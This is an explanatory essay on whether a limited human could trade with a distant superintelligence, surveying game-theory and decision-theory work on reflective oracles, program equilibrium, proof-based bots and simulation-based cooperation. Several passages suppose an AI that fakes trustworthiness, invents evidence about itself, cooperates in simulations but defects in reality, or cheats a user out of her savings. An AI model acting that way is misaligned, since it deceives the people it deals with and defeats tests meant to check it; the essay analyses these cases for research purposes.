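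*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike and colleagues, 2016) gives a solution for a very large set. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that use the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be heads, then outputs whichever side the oracle says is less likely. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs heads exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Players who share such an oracle can take each other's reasoning into account without running each other's programs.

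Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended this work. Their set contains every strategy that a computer could follow, and the best responses to beliefs about the set. In a repeated game with known rules, players with suitable beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules can also get there if they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable they think it is, and act as if it were true. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because Wyeth and colleagues deal with games that a computer can describe, and a payoff chosen at random from a continuous range is almost certainly a number that no computer can calculate.

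These results show that mutual prediction involves no contradiction, even though the regress of simulations can make it look incoherent. But the results offer little practical help to a human facing a superintelligence. A computer can only approximate a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* compares such an approximation to an algorithm you can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answers approach the right one, but you never know how close you are. The players also share a single oracle, so they are equally equipped to model each other, and they learn by playing repeatedly, which parties to an acausal trade can't do.

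Successful prediction wouldn't by itself produce a trade either. The only Nash equilibrium of a donation game played once is mutual refusal, so players who predicted each other perfectly and best-responded in the usual sense would both get 0.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this last obstacle for some pairs of agents. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents follow evidential decision theory and cooperate with an exact twin. They also start out favouring simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents always expect some connection between their own behaviour and the rest of the world. But a positive connection can still be too weak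 to justify cooperating. In the donation game, an evidential reasoner should give only if giving makes the other party more than a third likelier to give, and Meulemans and colleagues don't claim that a human and a superintelligence would be that closely connected.

### Moves, goals and dispositions

A limited agent can know something useful about a more capable one without predicting it perfectly. If you could predict every move of a much stronger chess player, you could play as well as she does. Since you can't, her moves will surprise you, but you can still be confident that she will beat you, because you know that she wants to win and how good she is at chess. Yudkowsky calls this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable outcome *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of inventing characters more intelligent than their author.

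A trade depends on a single move by the superintelligence, which is whether it gives. I think a human who knows its goals and ability can predict fairly confidently that it will not. A superintelligence that keeps bargains and one that cheats can have the same goals, so a human who knows only those goals cannot tell them apart. Her choice therefore has zero sensitivity to whether the superintelligence gives, and the superintelligence does better by refusing. She can work this out without predicting any of its other moves, so she should refuse too.

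A limited agent would need to know whether the superintelligence is disposed to reciprocate. People can sometimes know a machine's disposition without being able to follow its thinking. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Commentators thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped it win. Yet anyone who knew that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo only to win could have been sure that it would not lose on purpose for money.

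The same move is the main illustration in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a working outline for a conference of central bankers. Brunnermeier, an economist, distinguishes two ways one party can be at a disadvantage. Under asymmetric information, one party lacks a fact that the other could in principle tell her. Under *asymmetric understanding*, the other party acts on a rule that she can't translate into her own concepts, while it understands her well enough to anticipate her responses. He suggests that AI systems may have this advantage over people, partly because developers train them on much of what humanity has written about itself.

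Brunnermeier thinks the problem is more than the AI thinking more steps ahead. Experts had to learn a different way of judging positions before they could understand AlphaGo's move. If AlphaGo had only looked further along familiar lines of play, they could have recognised the point of the move as soon as they traced those lines. Once they had learned the new way of judging positions, the asymmetry on that point disappeared. A human considering a trade with a distant superintelligence can't learn in this way, because there is no comparable record of its choices to study afterwards.

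By his definition, you understand something well enough to answer a question if learning more true details about it wouldn't change your answer. His example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971, and the explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. By this standard, a human could understand whether a superintelligence reciprocates while knowing almost nothing else about it.

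Unlike aspirin, a superintelligence could adapt to what people believe about it and invent evidence about itself. Brunnermeier argues that rough models based on past results fail when the other party behaves strategically. A human would therefore need a reason to expect a superintelligence to reciprocate even when it could gain by only appearing to. With AlphaGo, that reason comes from knowing what its makers trained it to do and that it has never had any use for money. A human rarely knows such things about a distant superintelligence. Brunnermeier calls his argument speculative, and he analyses what would follow from asymmetric understanding without measuring how common it is.

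He also recommends that central banks facing AI traders use simple, strict rules or genuine randomisation, since the traders could work out anything subtler. Randomising protects a weaker party from a rival, as in matching pennies, but it is useless for trade because a coin flip has a sensitivity of zero. Simple rules are more promising, provided they still distinguish between the two.

### Putting odds on a computation you can't run

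A human who can't be certain what a superintelligence will do might still assign probabilities to its possible actions. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how, because it treats the result of any computation as already known. For example, a digit of π too far along for anyone to ever calculate has a fixed value, but someone who doesn't know that value should surely think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7.

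In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a method for assigning such probabilities, called *logical induction*. It works like a market in which each mathematical claim is a contract that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. The contract's price is the claim's probability. Simple programs trade these contracts and look for patterns in the prices. The method sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If claims of some kind kept proving true 70% of the time while their price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying them, so the price has to rise.

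The prices can become accurate for claims about very long computations well before anyone could run those computations. A claim about what a particular program outputs is one example, provided the human has the program or a good enough description of it. A limited reasoner can therefore have sensible expectations about a computation far too long for it to run.

But the method only guarantees good prices in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and it is much too slow to use in practice. It also relies on feedback about how similar claims turned out. A human can check her predictions about small programs by running the programs, but she will never learn what a distant superintelligence did. Experience with small programs might be a poor guide to large ones, particularly if the large ones have an interest in fooling her.

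Perfectly calibrated probabilities might not be enough. If half of all superintelligences are keepers and she gives each one a 50% chance of being a keeper, her probabilities are calibrated but her sensitivity is zero.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Greater ability can also be a disadvantage. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which being much more powerful than the predictor costs the agent money. Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) describes it under the name "Agent simulates predictor".

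1. The predictor can't run the agent's program. She reasons about it in general terms, makes a guess, and fills or empties the opaque box accordingly.
2. The agent can run all of the predictor's reasoning, so it calculates her guess before choosing.
3. Whatever she guessed, the second box now adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent has this ability and reasons this way. She doesn't need to simulate it to see that it will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty.
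5. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent that followed a logical decision theory but was too weak to calculate the guess would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

A logical decision theorist arguably shouldn't care about having calculated the guess, because the guess still depends on what kind of agent it is. It is hard to build an agent that still takes this dependence into account once it knows the guess. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two formal versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs about what will happen. In one version, the agent's axioms are stronger than the predictor's, and strong enough to show that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The agent can prove that taking one box leads to the million, so it takes one box and gets the money.

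In the other version, the predictor has the stronger axioms, but the agent can search through more proofs. The agent can follow everything she does but still can't prove that her method is reliable. It finds the argument for taking both boxes, takes them, and gets $1,000. Arguably, an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both. Either way, its extra computing power doesn't help, because it still has no way to see that her guess correctly tracks its choice.

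The donation game has the same structure. If a superintelligence calculates that a particular human will give, and treats this as settled, it does better by refusing. A human who foresees this will also refuse, and both get 0. The superintelligence could have had 2 if it had decided how to treat humans without counting its knowledge of this human's choice as a reason to exploit her.

A superintelligence that wants to trade with weaker parties has an incentive to restrain its own reasoning. It could still learn about the human if it kept that knowledge out of its decision about whether to give. But this restraint helps it trade only if the human can tell that the superintelligence exercises it. For that, she needs to know one fact about how the superintelligence makes decisions, which is easier than predicting its thoughts in general. However, a superintelligence that intended to cheat would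 also want her to believe that it restrains itself.

### Being settled first

The weaker party can sometimes benefit from being easier to predict. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Slepnev's game from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. If the human writes 9, the agent calculates this, treats it as fixed, and does best by writing 1. The human gets nine times as much as a far more capable opponent because her choice was settled before the opponent's.

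In the donation game, a human who always gives or always refuses leaves the superintelligence no reason to give, so she can profit only if she settles on a conditional policy. She might give 1 only if the superintelligence makes a double gift, in which it gives up 2 and she receives 6. If it accepts, she ends up with 6 − 1 = 5 and it ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it would get by refusing.

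However, the weaker party needs a better model to strike this harder bargain. The superintelligence now gives up 2 in the hope of receiving 3, so her sensitivity has to exceed two thirds instead of one third. She would have to be right about each kind of partner more than 83% of the time, up from 67%. If her choice is settled first, she can get a larger share of a trade, but she still has to distinguish partners who keep the bargain from those who cheat.

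The stronger party can also try to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts have an incentive to commit as early as they can. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. Kokotajlo describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when threats work and give in to commitments they have learned about.

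"First" here refers to the order in which each agent, in its own reasoning, learns about the other and decides, rather than to clock time. Races can therefore arise between parties who will never meet. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where other agents may be predicting your thoughts and acting on them. Bluffing is then impossible, and any further thought might lead you to discover a commitment that you would feel bound to accommodate.

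The danger is that both sides commit before they know enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what a fair division is, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other, and they go to war when they meet. In Slepnev's game, a human and an agent who both settled on 9 without considering each other would both get nothing. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious.

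Some people doubt that a less capable agent could so easily take advantage of a more capable one. The agent in Slepnev's game could adopt a policy of accepting 1 only half the time when the human writes 9. The human would then expect 4.5 from writing 9, less than the 5 she could get from an even split, so she would have no reason to write it. But this works only if she can foresee the policy. A human who can't tell how the agent responds to greedy demands might write 9 anyway, and the agent would then have to choose between accepting 1 and carrying out a punishment that hurts them both and that she didn't foresee.

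## Can a limited agent prove what a more capable one will do?

Rice's theorem rules out a test that correctly judges every possible trading partner, but a human only has to judge the partner she is dealing with. If she had its program, she might be able to prove that it would give in return. Most of the theory of such proofs is about *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

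### Cooperating only with exact copies

Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein studied program games in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In a program game, unlike an ordinary donation game, a player who switches to refusing may change what the other player does, because the other player's program reads the new code.

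The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which gives only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 0, because CliqueBot refuses to give to it.

But CliqueBot compares programs' text, not their behaviour, so two programs that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or is written in a different language. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a list of other approved programs would only partly solve this, because somebody would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it.

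CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it can't trade with a stronger partner. A superintelligence's own program must differ from the human's, because an identical program could do only what hers can. The superintelligence could submit a copy of her program to play in its place, but both would have to choose exactly the same text without any contact. And in an acausal trade nobody submits a program, so the superintelligence itself decides whether to give.

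### Looking for a proof

FairBot, the first program that Barasz and colleagues analyse, searches for a proof that the other program would give to it. It gives if it finds one and refuses otherwise. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers.

FairBot's search has no limit, so no real computer could run it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. The paper calls this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

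If the axioms prove only true statements, no partner can exploit either program, because any proof that the other program gives must be correct. For a human who decided this way, the chance *f* of giving to a cheat would be zero, and cheats couldn't learn to pass her test as they can a statistical one. Her chance *t* of giving to a keeper would be 1 if a proof that the keeper gives existed within her limit, and 0 otherwise. Her value as a trading partner therefore depends on which keepers have such proofs.

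### Why two FairBots don't wait for each other

FairBot gives to another FairBot, but this isn't obvious. Each gives only after proving that the other will, so a proof about one would seem to have to contain a proof about the other, and so on forever. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, all got the answer wrong at first. When Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail.

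Both programs give. Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the number-writing game in the previous section, was the first to prove this. His proof uses *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only about claims that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove that sentence about any claim. Critch illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and the system proves that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then also proves the hypothesis, which is false.

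Let A be the claim that the first FairBot gives, and B the claim that the second gives. The argument has four steps.

1. The first program's code shows that if B is provable, A is true.
2. The second program's code shows that if A is provable, B is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

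Each program therefore finds the proof it was looking for. The proof uses only the fact that each program would give if it found one, so neither has to run the other and there is no regress.

FairBots also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and even when they search for proofs from different axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, the two sets of axioms need only share a core that supports Löb's theorem and can prove that both sets include it, so a human and a superintelligence would not have to agree on all of mathematics.

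The same reasoning can lead two programs to refuse. CupodBot, another program from Critch and colleagues, gives unless it finds a proof that the other program refuses. Two CupodBots with a high enough limit both refuse, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot, because the self-fulfilling claim in their case is that both refuse.

### Payor's Lemma

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then both programs give". Critch and colleagues found this unsatisfying because such a sentence is hard to relate to anything the programs do. They asked whether the theorem could be proved without it. Payor's Lemma, named after James Payor, gives a proof of cooperation without the self-referring sentence, but it doesn't answer their question about Löb's theorem.

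Let X be the claim that both programs give, and let □X mean "X is provable". By the lemma, if the system can prove □(□X → X) → X, it can prove X.

1. X → (□X → X). If X is true, then it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □X → □(□X → X). Since line 1 is provable, anyone with a proof of X can turn it into a proof of □X → X.
3. □(□X → X) → X. This is the assumption.
4. □X → X. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
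5. □(□X → X). The system has just proved line 4, so line 4 is provable.
6. X. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem derives line 6 directly from line 4. Payor's Lemma also needs line 3, a stronger assumption, so it covers fewer cases. Reading two FairBots' code establishes only line 4, so deriving line 6 for them still requires Löb's theorem.

To use the lemma, you would write programs that satisfy line 3. Each would give if it could prove the conditional "if it is provable that both programs will give, then both will give." By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove that both programs give. If the axioms are sound, the partner does give, so the program is not exploited even though it gives after proving only the conditional.

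### Proofs of limited length

These arguments assume that the programs can find proofs of any length. Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited. Suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that a claim about *k* is true if it has a proof within a certain number of characters. Then the claim is true for every *k* above some threshold, as long as the permitted length grows fast enough with *k*. So two DupocBots with a high enough limit both give. With a limit of ten characters, they would both refuse, since ten characters aren't enough to prove anything useful.

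The theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computation, write large numbers compactly and use abbreviations. It also depends on how much longer a proof gets when you add a demonstration that it is valid, because the argument involves proofs about proofs. The length of the argument depends mainly on how many digits *k* has. Raising *k* from a million to a billion makes the limit a thousand times higher but adds only three digits to *k*, so the argument fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

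A limited agent might be able to check a proof that it could never have found. Critch and colleagues have their programs search for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. They point out that the search would end in a fraction of a second if the right proof happened to be first on the list. In an acausal trade, a superintelligence can't send a human the proof to check, so the human has to find it herself.

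### A small program and a large one

Critch's results also cover programs with unequal limits. He calls a program fair if it gives whenever it finds a proof, within its allowance, that the other program gives to it. The allowance is the program's own limit plus an amount that grows with the length of the other program's code. If proofs are efficient to check, this amount only has to grow a little faster than that length, so seven times the square of the length would be enough. Any two kinds of fair program then give to each other when both their limits exceed some threshold, however unequal those limits are.

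Suppose a human's program can search proofs of up to a million characters, a superintelligence's can search proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰, and the threshold, which nobody has calculated, is below a million. The human's program can't follow the superintelligence's search and doesn't need to. It can read in the other program's code that the superintelligence will give if there is a proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters that the human gives. Any proof short enough for the human's program is also short enough for the superintelligence's. The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that there is a proof this short that both give, so both programs will find it and give, and each party gets 2.

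If the superintelligence changed its program to refuse, no such proof would exist, so the human's program would also refuse and the superintelligence would get 0. The human's sensitivity is therefore 1, even though she can't predict anything else the superintelligence will do.

This works because one short rule determines whether the superintelligence gives. Its program might also contain a billion lines of physics code, but her proof would only have to show that this code can't affect the rule. She would still need an allowance large enough for a program of that length, and a way to describe the program in her proof.

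Suppose the superintelligence's program searches for a proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters that it will give to the human, refuses if it finds one, and gives otherwise. No such proof can exist, because the program would find it and refuse, which would make the proof wrong. So the program gives. The human's program can't prove this within a million characters, so it refuses, and the superintelligence loses 1 while the human gains 3. A longer proof does exist, which lists every string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters and confirms that none of them is a proof that the superintelligence's program will give. But it is far too long for the human's program to find.

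### Results checked by computer

Nobody would want to be that program, but simpler and more natural programs can also give even when there is no short proof that they will. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined many such cases in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using Lean, a programming language with a small core program that checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which doesn't make the results less reliable, because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. The paper's examples use the same payoffs as the donation game.

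One of their results settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot refuses and CupodBot gives. The two programs look identical except that "give" and "refuse" are swapped, which suggests that they do opposite things. But Critch and colleagues couldn't rule out that swapping the words would change which proofs are short enough to find.

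Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a proof system in which swapping the symbols for giving and refusing throughout any valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The programs must therefore do opposite things. DupocBot never gives to a program that refuses, so DupocBot refuses and CupodBot gives, whatever limit they share. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot loses 1.

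So a human who gives a superintelligence the benefit of the doubt can lose by doing so, even if both can search for equally long proofs. The result is also discouraging for cautious traders, because DupocBot can't prove that CupodBot will give here, even though CupodBot does.

Some other cases remain open. CupodTrollBot gives to every program except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the other program's code is CupodBot's. When it meets DupocBot, it finds no such proof and gives. To give in return, DupocBot would have to prove within its own limit that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Whether it can do this depends on how long a proof must be to show that the proof system contains no short contradiction, which is an unsolved problem. Duclaux and colleagues paired twelve programs in every possible way and determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine depend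 on similar questions.

A superintelligence would probably want to be more selective than FairBot, which gives even to programs that always give. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would refuse a partner that always refuses. PrudentBot and FairBot give to each other if they can search for proofs of any length. But FairBot refuses a partner that always refuses because it finds no proof that the partner will give, and proving that a search will fail can take a lot of computation. If PrudentBot and DupocBot have the same limit on proof length, nobody knows whether both give or both refuse.

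Even very short programs are easy to misjudge. In 2022 Critch and colleagues set readers an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that refuses if it can prove that its giving would imply the other's refusal. They said it would give to a partner that always gives. Duclaux and colleagues show that it refuses everyone once its proof-search limit is high enough. If the program refuses, the statement "if I give, you refuse" is trivially true, because the program doesn't give. Finding a proof of that statement would make the program refuse, and so make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem the program does find one.

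Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program that could read each other's code in full, with higher-payoff programs becoming more common over time. In every population, all the remaining programs ended up giving to each other. In some populations only DupocBot remained, but in most it coexisted with programs that always give and programs that do whatever the other program would do against one that always gives. None of the eight kinds could do better against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot itself does. For these results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. When they assumed that such proofs do fit, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

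However, no proof-based program cooperates with every fair partner. According to Barasz and colleagues, if a program in a broad class refuses partners who always refuse, some fair program will be too complicated or slow for the two to cooperate. They omit the full proof because it is long.

### Traders without source code

Critch imagines two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their decisions at the same moment. Neither decision causes the other, yet it is logically impossible for one program to print "refuse" while the other prints "give". This is close to an acausal trade, but each program benefits from its disposition to give only because somebody has already supplied its code to the other.

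Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same reasoning. Inspectors from each of two organisations would examine the other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true because each organisation's policy is to cooperate once it can tell that the other will. This method also requires that both organisations can be inspected.

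A human can't inspect a superintelligence that is too far away to contact. She could imagine a program for it and prove that this program would give to her, but her proof would be just as valid if the real superintelligence ran a different program. If she gave because of this proof, she would give whether the superintelligence kept its side of the trade or cheated, so her sensitivity would be zero.

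A proof becomes useful once she has evidence about which program the superintelligence runs, but it can't make up for weak evidence. Suppose her evidence leads her to a program she can prove will give 70% of the time if the superintelligence is a keeper, and leads her to such a program 10% of the time if it is a cheat. Her sensitivity is then 0.6, however rigorous her proofs are. That is enough for the donation game, where she needs a third. Program games avoid this problem by giving each program the other's true code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and say their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not practical.

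### Systems without short proofs

Even with the right code, a human might not find a proof. The programs in these theorems are a few lines long and built around an explicit rule for when to give. A trained superintelligence might have no such rule in its code. Its decision could depend on billions of numerical weights together, and the shortest proof of what it will do might be a record of its entire calculation. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their programs and large neural networks, and expect research into how networks work internally to help close it.

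DupocBot refuses any program that it can't analyse, even one that would have given. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rewards partners for making their cooperation easy to verify. A superintelligence that wanted to trade could make its giving depend on a simple rule and arrange the rest of its code so that a human could prove that nothing overrides the rule. Soares's hidden password would then not help a cheat, because a program that would betray her has no valid proof that it won't. This is a promising answer to his objection when she can read the AI's code. A distant superintelligence could build itself this way too, but its design would influence her only if she had some way to learn about it.

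Critch and colleagues think similar results may hold for agents that don't use formal logic. In their view, such an agent needs a language that can describe computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They also describe a version of DupocBot that gives with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program gives with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.9, two such programs both give at least 80% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 = 1.8 in the donation game. Neither program has to prove that the other will certainly give, but each still has to prove that the probability is high enough.

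## Can running a simulation of the other agent take the place of a proof?

Often the easiest way to find out what a program does is to run it. Even if there is no short proof that a trained superintelligence would do its part in a trade, someone with its code and a big enough computer could run it and see what it decides.

"The Hour I First Believed", Scott Alexander's 2018 April Fools' Day essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the popular picture of acausal trade. Two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. You think of a deal, and the other player learns about it by simulating you. You then simulate the other player, see that they accept the deal and will stick to it, and cooperate, without either of you having to trust the other.

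An agent could simulate the other agent's program and do whatever it does. If both agents use this method, neither ever gets an answer, even if both have supercomputers, because each simulated agent must simulate the other before answering. The method works if only one agent uses it and the other knows this, because the other agent then gets back exactly what it gives.

### A program that sometimes gives without looking

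Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a simple repair in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program has two instructions:

1. With a small probability *e*, give without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose a human and a superintelligence both use this program with *e* = 0.1. The human's program has a 90% chance of running the superintelligence's program, which then has a 90% chance of running the human's program, and so on. If the fourth program in the chain gives outright, the third copies it, the second copies the third, and the human's program copies the second. However long the chain gets, its last program gives, so all the others do too.

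The chain contains (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations on average, which is 9 if *e* is 0.1 and 99 if *e* is 0.01. It could be very long, but if *e* is 0.1, the chance of 100 or more simulations is about 1 in 38,000.

A party that always refuses still receives a gift with probability *e*, so it expects 3*e*, while a party that always gives gets 2. Refusing is therefore no better than giving if *e* is at most 2/3. Giving only some of the time doesn't help either, since a party that gives with probability *p* expects 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*, which increases with *p* whenever *e* is below 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a game whose payoffs are all 1 higher. The limit also follows from the sensitivity condition, because the program gives to a giver with probability 1 and to a refuser with probability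 *e*, so its sensitivity is 1 − *e*.

Unlike DupocBot, this program loses an average of *e* to cheats. A smaller *e* reduces the loss but makes the chains longer. Interviewing Oesterheld in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggested that going back and forth like this is wasteful, since two proof-based programs only need to find one proof. Oesterheld agreed, but pointed out that a program could check whether its partner is of the same kind. If so, it can skip the chain, because every chain ends in giving.

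A party that relies on simulation can also trade with one that relies on proof, and they don't have to agree on a method beforehand. For example, if DupocBot meets Oesterheld's program, it can derive from the code that its partner will give if DupocBot gives. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that its partner will give, so both give.

Oesterheld's program also gives to partners that always give, including Soares's rock. Filan thought this was a pity, since most things in the world are more like rocks than like agents. Oesterheld was less sure. If another strategist wrote the partner's program, a partner that seems to always give might be a test. The strategist might have chosen at random between a program that always gives and one that simulates how you treat the first program and gives only if you give to it. You could then be inside that simulation, and exploiting the "rock" would lose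 you the second program's gift.

### Punishment in a game played once

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Giving outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation further up the chain corresponds to a later one. The same method can turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a game played once, provided the strategies depend only on the other player's last move. Parties to an acausal trade can each respond to what the other does in a simulation, even though they can't punish each other afterwards.

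The recipe runs into difficulty with more than two parties. A program that copies two others has to run both, and each of those runs two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that with *e* = 0.1, the chance that this process ever ends is at most one in nine. Each program could instead simulate one of the others at random. That is enough in a simple three-player prisoner's dilemma, but not when a player has to punish whoever refused first. If you simulate Bob and see him refuse, he may be cheating, or he may be punishing Carol for something she did in his own simulation.

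Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw the length of its chain at the start. The program then runs all the others with part of its list of random numbers removed, which forces them to draw shorter chains. Every chain therefore ends, and a program can use the whole history instead of only the last move. Many of the runs are duplicates, so storing their results keeps the expected computing time finite.

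If the programs all read the same random numbers, they can sustain any average outcome that is better for each party than the worst the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, they can't always do so. Suppose three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer has no effect against a defector. A pirate who defects only in long chains of simulations can be caught only by programs that run even longer chains. The other two draw their chain lengths independently, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only run each other can't keep all three pirates cooperating, unless they are allowed to punish by never halting.

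Two distant civilisations have no obvious way to share random numbers, but Cooper and colleagues prove that they don't need to when each party's payoff is a sum of separate parts, as in the donation game, where a party loses 1 if it gives and gains 3 if the other gives. Their result also covers unequal bargains. If the human always gives and the superintelligence gives 60% of the time, she gets 0.8 and it gets 2.4, and both do better than they would by refusing. But the theorem doesn't determine which bargain the parties will settle on, and they can't discuss it.

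### Two agents watching one simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a device that takes both agents' code, simulates their game and shows them the result before they choose. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have just watched one know that they are real and refuse to cooperate, whatever they saw.

The device therefore has to offer a simulation to the simulated agents too, with, say, a 1% chance of declining each time. An agent that has watched a series of simulations in which everyone gave can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose each agent gives until it sees a refusal and then refuses. With the donation game's payoffs, an agent that refuses first gets 3 if it is real, which has a 1% chance. Otherwise, the agents watching it refuse too, and it gets 0 in the real game. Its expected payoff is 0.03 if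 it refuses and 2 if it gives.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely. It also allows the same extortion as repeated games. For example, one agent might demand a free gift whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and stop cooperating forever if it doesn't get one.

Running simulations on a shared device is a good way for two AIs in one building to cooperate, but distant parties have no such device. The method also works only if the agents can't tell a simulation from reality and, even when simulated, care only about the real outcome. A superintelligence that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and refuse in reality.

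### When only one party can simulate

A superintelligence could probably simulate a human completely, but the human couldn't do the same to it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to find out what the other will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it isn't, Bobble gets $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank.

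Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, Bobble, before deciding. In one equilibrium she still walks away. In the other, she simulates Bobble five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation became cheaper, Bobble would cheat less, because otherwise Alice would have a reason to simulate every time, but she wouldn't simulate more often.

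Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, when it takes few resources, can benefit both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player being simulated. It can also do harm. In one example, two founders would split a startup's profits, and one of them would protect the money with a password. If the other can simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and never joins the startup, so both are worse off.

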